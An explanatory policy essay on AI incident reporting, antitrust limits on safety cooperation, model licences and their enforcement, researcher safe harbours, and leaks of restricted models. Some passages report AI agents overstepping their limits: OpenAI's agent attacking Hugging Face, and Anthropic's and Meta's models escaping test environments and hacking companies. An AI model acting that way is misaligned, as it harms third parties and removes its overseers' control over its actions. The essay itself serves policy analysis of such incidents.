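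Deadlines for reporting incidents vary with the harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, with fuller reports later.

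The United States has no equivalent national duty. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft bill that would require the largest developers to report critical incidents and fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The two members moved the reporting duty into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator Mark Warner proposed a voluntary reporting system instead.

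The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why organisations need to share warnings quickly. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence of disclosures. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agent was responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests because a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Meta later reported a similar escape. If the first developer to have such an accident, or even a near miss, had warned the others confidentially, they could have checked their own test environments.

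The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, because a legal duty to report every anomaly would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. It also warns that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem automatically obliges them to tell a regulator. The Forum's members would be subject to these duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. The point about near misses is still reasonable, but it assumes that companies report them voluntarily, and the Forum has published no figures showing that they do.

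A third approach copies the information sharing and analysis centres of cybersecurity. In the US, banks, power companies and other industries use these centres to pool warnings about attacks. A company reports an attack in confidence, analysts remove details that would identify the company, and the centre alerts the other members. In June 2026, an executive order directed US agencies to set up a related body, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, with companies that volunteer, and on 14 July the White House announced one called Gold Eagle. It covers weaknesses that AI discovers in other software, such as a hole in a bank's database, so a developer would need a different channel to learn that a new jailbreak works on its model.

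| Channel | What people report | To whom | How fast | Protection | Public figures on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other members | No public deadline | Confidentiality; fixed list of uses | None |
| Flaw coordination centre (proposed) | Reproducible flaws | The centre and affected developers | Before publication | Safe harbour for researchers | None |
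| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority if life is in imminent danger | Exemption from public records requests | First annual summary due in 2027 |
| Gold Eagle | Software weaknesses found with AI | US agencies and participating companies | No public deadline | Participation is voluntary | None |

### Competition law and the request for an exemption

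Competitors who talk to each other risk breaking competition law (antitrust law in the US). The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead's worries about cooperation on AI safety were that developers might restrict output, fix prices, divide up markets or exchange commercially sensitive information.

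The risk of a conversation between rival developers depends on its subject. A developer runs little risk by describing a jailbreak to a rival, more by revealing when its next model will launch, and still more by agreeing with the rival that neither will launch before June.

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a similar distinction in 2014, when they stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but not for coordinating release dates or the pace of development. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, they had asked for comments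 on a replacement but had not issued one.

The dispute became public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for slower AI development and ask the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

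Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a place for such an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

Most competition officials who spoke publicly were sceptical of an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a way for large companies to keep out smaller ones. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust work under the previous administration, said legitimate safety collaboration needed no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026)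 called the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies.

One of those experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. Developers that agreed to slow down would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

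On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement to slow AI when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of warnings, but it shows the limits of official guidance. Agencies can tell companies what they will not prosecute, but only Congress could stop customers from suing.

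Developers probably don't need an exemption to share warnings and technical findings. The Forum's members have shared such information since 2025 without one. The developers in the worked example don't need to agree on anything either, because each sees the same five estimates and decides for itself not to publish. However, a court might see an exchange of opinions about whether to release a model as a disguised agreement, so it would be safer for developers to share test results and the evidence behind them than to share their intentions. An exemption matters much more if developers want to promise each other a delay, as they might have to when each would profit from releasing first.

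### Trade secrets and liability

A useful warning often reveals valuable information. To explain why a model deceives its users, for example, a developer might have to describe how it trained the model. A company can lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't keep the secret reasonably confidential, so it will want a confidentiality agreement before it sends any details. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets and the division of liability among the problems that remain after companies have dealt with competition law.

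A warning can also become evidence against the company that sends it. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw on 1 March, warns its competitors the same day, and finishes its repair on 1 April. If somebody uses the flaw to cause harm on 15 March, the victim's lawyers can use the warning to prove that the developer knew about the flaw. The developer's own lawyers might therefore have advised it not to send the warning. Competitors that received the warning can no longer claim ignorance if they leave the flaw in their own models, which gives them a good reason to repair it but also a reason not to join the channel.

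Lawmakers could bar courts from accepting a warning as evidence against the developer that shared it, while still allowing victims to prove negligence from the developer's internal records. A general immunity would go too far, because a developer could report a flaw, leave it unrepaired and escape responsibility.

Assessors need permission to share warnings as well as protection, because terms like those in OpenAI's 2025 supplier contract stop them from telling another developer about a flaw they found in an unreleased model. A developer could allow such warnings without revealing much if the assessor described only the attack, not the model's name or abilities.

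## Licences and terms of use after release

A developer can negotiate with a few assessors and vet a few hundred organisations, but it can't do either with the millions of users a public release may reach, so it publishes one set of terms for everyone. These terms are easy to write but much harder to enforce against users in other countries, particularly once those users have a copy of the model.

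### Three kinds of terms

An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of use, so an open-source licence cannot forbid uses such as surveillance. Apache 2.0 and MIT, the best-known open-source licences, were written for software, but many AI developers now attach them to model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that such a licence alone doesn't make a model open source, because developers usually keep the training code and data private.

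Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people download a model but ban specified harmful uses. The RAIL licence for BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, prohibits uses such as surveillance and disinformation. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tool that assembles such licences from 10 mandatory and 15 optional clauses. People used it to create more than 300 licences in 14 months. Meta's Llama licences also ban specified uses and add commercial conditions.

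Terms of service apply to a model that stays on the developer's servers. They often ban the same things as licences do, but the customer accepts them in exchange for access that the developer can withdraw.

| | Open-source licence | Licence with use restrictions | API terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Apache 2.0, MIT | RAIL, Llama 4 | OpenAI's terms of use |
| What the user gets | Weights | Weights | Answers from a hosted model |
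| Banned uses | None | A list | A list |
| Duty when sharing a changed model | Keep the licence text and notices | Pass on the licence and its bans | Does not arise, as the user has no copy |
| What the developer can do about a breach | Sue | Sue, or demand deletion | Close the account, or sue |

Open-source licences are the most common licences for released AI models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence, and only 21.2% had a use policy mentioned in their documentation or licence.

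It is unclear whether developers are moving towards or away from restrictive licences. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with unrestricted licences were losing share of downloads, mainly to models with use policies. Since then, some large developers have chosen less restrictive licences. Google announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that the newest Gemma models would use Apache 2.0 instead of its own restrictive terms. Meta released a small model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

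A few developers release models under a permissive licence but also try to restrict their use. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but has also published a usage policy for them, which the models' documentation doesn't mention. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often override such a policy, because Apache 2.0 grants broad rights unconditionally and lists all the conditions for sharing. Alibaba would probably have no grounds to sue someone who broke its policy but followed the licence.

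### Inside the Llama 4 licence

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is a typical restrictive licence. A user agrees to it by clicking "I Accept" or by using the model.

The banned uses are in a separate policy, which the licence makes part of the agreement. Meta's policies for Llama have banned, among other things, promoting terrorism, harassing people, impersonating them without consent, and practising medicine or law without a professional licence. The policy can also exclude users by location. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not give people or companies based in the European Union the rights to any Llama 4 model that handles more than one medium, such as text and images, though they may use other companies' products that contain such a model.

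A start-up that publishes a version of Llama 4 fine-tuned to answer farmers' questions owns its modifications, but it must include a copy of Meta's agreement, display the words "Built with Llama", and begin the new model's name with "Llama". The naming rule also applies to a different model that the start-up trains on Llama 4's answers. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier Gemma models, let developers add their own terms to a derived model as long as these did not conflict with Google's. In theory, the restrictions therefore still apply however many times a model is modified.

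The commercial conditions affect far fewer people. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Meta set a much lower threshold for Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026. A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

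Meta may end the Llama 4 licence if the user breaks any term, and the user must then delete the model. The agreement provides no notice period or chance to fix the breach, whereas OpenAI's GPT-2 partners had 30 days to fix a serious breach. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama 4 infringes their intellectual property automatically loses the licence.

The rules can also change after a user downloads the model. In the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google reserved the right to update its list of banned uses "from time to time". Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* refers users to a web page for the most recent version. A clinic that built a product on one of these models could find that a use it relied on is now forbidden. Changing the rules lets a developer respond to unforeseen dangers, but it makes the model a riskier basis for a business. A court also may not hold users to a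 change they never saw.

### Whether a developer owns the weights

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that many of these terms would hold up in a US court. Their argument in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) is based on how software licences work. A programmer owns the copyright in her code, so others need her permission to copy it, which her licence gives on certain conditions. Anyone who copies the code without meeting those conditions infringes her copyright, and she can sue them even if they have never dealt with her. If model weights have no copyright, however, nobody needs permission to copy them, so the developer can't use copyright to enforce the licence's conditions.

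Model weights may not be protected by copyright, for two reasons. First, US law protects only works with a human author. Developers choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the billions of numbers automatically. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of AI-generated pictures, comparing a user's prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Second, copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

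Courts extend copyright protection to compiled software, which is as unreadable as model weights. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because compiled software is a translation of code that a person wrote, while nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. This distinction seems fair, although a court might give more credit than they do to the choices developers make in training.

Developers might have a copyright in something closely related to the weights. The program that runs a model is probably protected, but users can easily run the weights with a different program. A developer could claim copyright in its selection of training data, but collecting everything available on the internet involves little creative selection. It could also argue that the model contains copies of works it owns, but this would help the authors who are suing AI companies, because they make much the same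 argument about their own books.

The question is still open. Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent in 2026, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no consensus on whether open-source licences can govern weights. Meta seems to have drafted the Llama 4 licence with this uncertainty in mind, since the licence grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights" without specifying what those rights are.

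### What contract law can do instead

A developer without a copyright can still sue for breach of contract, provided the user agreed to the terms. Agreement is easy to prove if the user clicked a button to accept, as people must to download Llama from its official source. It is harder to prove when a site shows only a link to the terms and treats any use as acceptance, an arrangement lawyers call browsewrap. According to *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), most licences on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub resemble browsewrap. US courts are often unwilling to enforce terms that users had no clear notice of.

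A contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose Ana clicks "I Accept", downloads Llama 4, fine-tunes it and uploads her version under the MIT licence, without Meta's terms. Ben downloads it from her page and uses it to run a harassment campaign. Meta can sue Ana because she broke her contract by not passing the terms on. Ben has no contract with Meta. If Meta has a copyright in the weights, it can sue him too, since Ana could not give him rights she didn't have. If it has none, it probably can't. Enforcing the terms against later users therefore depends on copyright much more than enforcing them against the original downloader does.

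Federal copyright law can also override a contract that would create something like a copyright where none exists. American courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that an agreement between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright and can be enforced. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying the transcriptions. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed similar claims by the social network X against a company that collected its users' public posts.

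These decisions threaten some terms more than others. Many developers forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. Henderson and Lemley consider this the term least likely to be upheld, because it restricts the copying of material the developer doesn't own and limits competition. A ban on impersonating people is more likely to be upheld, since it protects privacy and reputation rather than restricting copying. The terms that matter most for safety are therefore more likely to be upheld than those with the most commercial value. Even so, a developer would struggle to prove its own losses from a breach. If someone makes fake sexual images of a colleague, the colleague suffers the harm but is not a party to the licence.

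Henderson and Lemley concluded that legislators should ban harmful uses directly, because a statute applies to people whether or not they have agreed to a licence. But a US statute could not ban everything a licence can, since the constitution protects some speech that developers may want to forbid, such as certain kinds of disinformation. Licences can also forbid too much. One early RAIL licence prohibited using an image model to give medical advice, and Henderson and Lemley argue that blanket bans on medical uses could do harm if they became widespread.

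### How restrictions disappear

Studies of Hugging Face suggest that people commonly release derived models under licences that omit the original's restrictions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models and traced how licences changed as people built new models from old ones. When a model derived from Gemma had a different licence from the original, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Neither contains Google's bans on certain uses, though Google's terms required anyone who distributed a derived model to pass on a copy of the agreement.

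*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and about 140,000 software projects to see whether projects kept the licence restrictions of the models they used. In 35.5% of the cases in which a project used a model, the project's permissive licence dropped the model's restrictions. Licences written for AI, with their use restrictions, carried over to the project only 0.4% of the time.

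These figures may overstate the number of violations, because Jewitt and colleagues looked for code that loads a model by name. A program that fetches Llama from its official page each time it runs may not be redistributing the model, so its author might not have to include the licence. The result matters even without a violation, because people who use the program may never see the restrictions.

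Carelessness probably explains much of this. Permissive licences usually require only that people include the licence text and a copyright notice, but developers often omit even these. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only seven (1.5%) of 462 models and datasets labelled as permissively licensed by leading organisations included both. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did. Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype that could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the licence conflicts in software projects, so most of the developers could have complied by choosing a different licence. Automatic checks on hosting sites could prevent many such mistakes, but they would not stop someone from removing the terms on purpose.

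### Enforcement so far

By December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a ban on harmful uses, though there had been obvious opportunities. Almost all licences for the image generator Stable Diffusion contain terms that would prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, but many people have used the model to do this. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images, made with altered open models. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, not on a licence.

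Developers have reasons not to enforce their licences in court. Many of them trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbid it. If a developer persuaded a judge to enforce its own terms strictly, it would strengthen the case of websites that want to sue it. If it lost, the ruling would show publicly that its terms were unenforceable, whereas an untested licence may still deter cautious companies.

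Hosting sites have done more than courts to enforce licences. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that the company's staff cited a ban on political uses in the licence of a project on which the model was based. The licence was enforced in this case, but the removal may have suppressed satire. Hugging Face at first hid the details of the removal request and disclosed some of them only after press coverage.

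Removing a model from one site doesn't remove copies elsewhere. In March 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted unauthorised copies of its first Llama model. It gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

Breaches are also hard to detect. McDuff and colleagues found that tools for tracking whether users follow a licence are "severely lacking". They hope fingerprints in models or watermarks in their output will eventually help trace misuse. A match would show which model somebody had used, but the developer would still have to identify that person. Commercial conditions are much easier to enforce. A company that sells access to Muse Spark Open has to advertise the service, and it has money and a reputation to lose.

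A company that offers its model through an API can enforce its terms by cutting off access, without help from a court or a hosting site. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, for breaking its usage policies. The ban took effect at once and didn't raise the question of who owns the weights. If the same developer had downloaded an open-weight model, the model's creator could have ended the licence and demanded deletion, but the chatbot could have kept running.

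Control over an API has limits too. A banned user may return under another name, and catching misuse means examining conversations that customers may want to keep private. Developers also don't enforce all of their terms. Henderson and Lemley found models that readily answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice, although the terms disallowed that use.

### Researchers who have to break the rules

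Researchers have to request instructions for making a weapon to find out whether a model will provide them. Most terms of service forbid such requests, and the developer's monitoring may not distinguish researchers from criminals. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Independent researchers usually lack the permission for their tests that assessors with a contract have.

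Researchers who keep their accounts can be affected too. Those who depend on an account for other work may fear losing it, and so study milder problems or share a serious finding only with a few friends. Longpre and colleagues based this description on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it does not show how common such behaviour is. The fear is understandable, though. While researchers were investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied protected works, the company warned in its terms that if users infringed copyright, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." It removed the sentence after researchers complained.

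Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed the developer's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension.

The legal promise is simpler to keep because a developer has time to look at what someone did before deciding whether to sue. Its value depends on who judges whether that person acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues did not want the company alone to decide this, since it could then withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

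The technical promise is harder because criminals would claim to be researchers too. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers get protected accounts, as a professor vouches for students in the genomic system. Alternatively, developers could keep suspending accounts but offer a transparent appeal. This would suit people without an institution because they wouldn't need to be vetted first, but a suspension could interrupt their work for weeks.

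Developers have since made some concessions. They run programmes for approved security teams and biologists, and OpenAI permits researchers to publish independent findings about released models. But the companies decide whom to approve, and permission to publish does not stop a company from suspending the researcher's account. Longpre was still calling for safe harbours in 2025.

Researchers face less legal risk in the US than many of them may think. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing a system they are allowed to use. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. In 2024, the Copyright Office took the position that getting round a model's safeguards does not violate the ban on bypassing copy protection.

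Researchers still face some risk. The Justice Department's policy covers work on security flaws, which may not include a study of, for example, racial bias. It also concerns criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing. A researcher who clicked to accept the terms could face a claim for breach of contract, and even a weak claim is expensive to defend. The company can also close the researcher's account without having a legal claim.

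Researchers can avoid that last risk by studying open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely. But Longpre and colleagues noted that researchers prefer to test the systems that millions of people already use, and many of those are available only through an account.

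## Weighing openness against control

OpenAI gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to four partners before it released them to the public. A larger group of partners is more likely to find a dangerous flaw, but each additional partner could also leak the model. Publishing the weights removes any limit on who has access.

### How many partners to trust

Suppose each partner finds a given flaw with probability p and leaks the model with probability q, independently of the others. All n partners miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. By the same reasoning, the model leaks with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. If finding the flaw is worth 1 and a leak costs c, the expected net value is:

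[1 − (1 − p)^n] − c × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

In this example, with illustrative figures, each partner has a 30% chance of finding the flaw (p = 0.3) and a 2% chance of causing a leak (q = 0.02), and a leak does three times as much harm as finding the flaw does good (c = 3). The fifth partner raises the chance of finding the flaw by 7.2 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 1.8 points. Because a leak counts three times as much, the added risk is equivalent to losing 5.5 points from the chance of finding the flaw, which is less than the gain. For the sixth partner, the gain is only 5.0 points and the equivalent loss is 5.4, so the best number of partners is five.

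The last two columns of the table change one assumption each.

| Partners | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of a leak | Net value | Net value if the tests overlap | Net value without sharing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 51% | 4% | 0.391 | **0.301** | 0.498 |
| 5 | 83% | 10% | **0.544** | 0.207 | 0.802 |
| 6 | 88% | 11% | 0.540 | 0.155 | 0.847 |
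| 12 | 99% | 22% | 0.340 | −0.146 | **0.915** |
| 40 | Over 99.9% | 55% | −0.663 | −1.163 | 0.769 |

In the column on overlapping tests, there is a 50% chance that none of the partners' methods can detect the flaw. Otherwise, each partner finds it with probability 0.6. A single partner still has a 30% chance of success, but extra partners mostly repeat each other's work, and even forty can't raise the chance above 50%. The best number of partners falls to two. A developer in this position would gain more from adding one partner with a different method than from adding several with the same method.

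In the last column, the partners use the model on the developer's servers, which lowers the chance that one of them leaks it from 2% to 0.2% and raises the best number of partners to 12. This access may be shallower, making each partner less likely to find the flaw. But even if that probability, p, fell to 0.2, the best number would be 16, with a net value of 0.88, far higher than with five partners who have the weights.

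The best number of partners also depends heavily on how much harm a leak would do. If the harm is ten times the value of finding the flaw, the best number is two. Above fifteen times, the developer should not share the model with anybody, because even one partner's 2% chance of leaking it outweighs a 30% chance of finding the flaw. A leak of GPT-2 would have done far less harm. OpenAI expected to publish the full model within months unless something went wrong, so a leak would mainly have brought the date forward. If the harm of a leak is no greater than the value of finding the flaw, the best number is nine, which suggests that OpenAI could have justified using more than four partners. Its four partners also studied different subjects, so each danger had in effect a single tester.

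The formula assumes that the developer fixes whatever the partners find and that leaks are independent, although several partners may rely on the same careless supplier. It also treats every partner as equally risky, whether a professor with one laptop or a company with thousands of employees.

### Leaks by approved users

In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, with researchers it approved case by case. Somebody soon posted a download link on the message board 4chan, which spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. A Meta spokesperson said that some people had tried to bypass the approval process, but that the company still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

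Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead (U.S. Senate, 2023). The number matters because each additional person with access raises the risk of a leak. If Meta approved 200 people and each had a 2% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak was about 98%.

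Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* gave each researcher a right to use the model for non-commercial research. Researchers could not transfer this right, and they lost it automatically if they broke any term. Meta therefore had a strong claim against whoever leaked the file, if it could identify them, but it had little power over anyone who downloaded the file afterwards. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), one of its takedown requests that March, named a single GitHub repository and alleged that most copies of it infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. But the model was also on BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to one another, so no single host could remove it.

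The licence did restrain people who wanted to follow the rules. *Runaway LLaMA* noted that Stanford researchers who had built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

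The known harm from the LLaMA leak was small. Three months later, the senators feared fraud and malware, but the actual uses they could cite included people automating conversations on the dating app Tinder. The leak is good evidence that weights shared with many people will not stay private, but it does little to show that such a failure is always a disaster.

Another model leaked through an early-access customer in January 2024. The French developer Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. A compressed copy then appeared on 4chan, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of one of those customers, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reported that the leaked model matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests.

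Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy. A watermark that differs between customers can show which of them a file came from, and this may be how Mistral traced the leak. Tracing a leak makes a contract much easier to enforce and might deter a careful employee, but it doesn't bring the file back. Stability AI had learned this in 2022, when the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked during its staged release.

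### The Mythos breach

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview without releasing the weights. Members of a private Discord group got in the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, which drew on a Bloomberg investigation. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's web address using the way Anthropic had named earlier models and information hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services. They were still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

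Anthropic said it had found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that, according to Bloomberg's source, the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The group apparently used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. That was lucky, because in Anthropic's own tests the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks.

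David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, wasn't surprised by the leak. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each company Anthropic added made a leak more likely. He is right that the number of people matters more than the number of contracts. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach among 2,000 people would be about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got into the model, but his only evidence was how easy this breach had been.

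Anthropic's approvals bound the chosen organisations and limited what they could use Mythos for, but they didn't make a contractor protect its login details as well as Anthropic protected its own. Hosting the model limited the damage, since the group could use Mythos but had no copy of it, and Anthropic could shut them out once it knew about them. A developer that relies on withdrawing access has to notice misuse quickly, which proved difficult in this case, as the group had access for two weeks.

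A hosted model can also lose some of its value without a breach if another developer trains a model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that the White House accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable, although some AI experts are sceptical. If the accusation is true, Moonshot needed only ordinary customer access to copy some of Fable's ability.

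### Rebuilding a withheld model

Contracts and secure servers cannot stop someone from building a similar model independently. Connor Leahy, then a student, rebuilt the full GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it. Crootof reported that he planned to publish his copy but changed his mind to help establish norms of responsible release. His restraint stopped mattering once Vanya Cohen and a colleague published their own copy, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

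Cohen's copy appeared about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Students can no longer afford to rebuild the best models, but well-funded companies release open-weight models that catch up about as quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. The difference in score was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

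The gap is somewhat larger in cybersecurity. UK AISI put it at four to seven months in summer 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The open models in that comparison included GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. By October Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed six to seven months behind.

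These estimates depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public test data, but by eight to ten months on those with private test data. Public questions can end up in training data, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate, at least for the period the analysis covers.

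Withholding a dangerous model thus gives everyone else roughly four to ten months before they have to deal with an open equivalent. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. An attacker who later downloads an equally capable model won't be able to use those flaws against people who have updated their browsers.

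### The case for openness

*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that open models get wider scrutiny because anyone can test them without asking a central decision-maker for permission. Experiments on a downloaded model are also easier to repeat, because its developer cannot change or withdraw it. Scrutiny by volunteers is especially valuable where a developer has little commercial reason to look. A company may never test its safeguards in a language that few of its customers speak, but a researcher who speaks it can download the weights and run the tests.

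Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders run it, but doesn't by itself let them check the developer's safety work. The same paper examined 40 prominent language models from 2019 to 2023. Developers were fairly evenly split on whether to publish weights, but they mostly kept their training data and safety tests private.

Openness also helps researchers without much money or the right connections. Crootof warned in 2019 that closed publication systematically favours large research institutions over small ones. Researchers can download an open model without an approval process and adapt it to a local language or a specialised task. The model is free, but running it requires paying for computers and staff, and the paper concedes that large organisations tend to save the most. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot itself had to stop accepting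 new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A small university could download a model of that size and still be unable to use it.

The argument about power has become more prominent since 2023. On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. They argued that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and create single points of failure (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). They also argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face had just used open-weight models to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents.

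Events in June had supported the point about single points of failure. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models that month, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access to Mythos, while some early testers such as Cisco kept theirs, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). A government cannot switch off a model that a foreign agency already has on its own computers.

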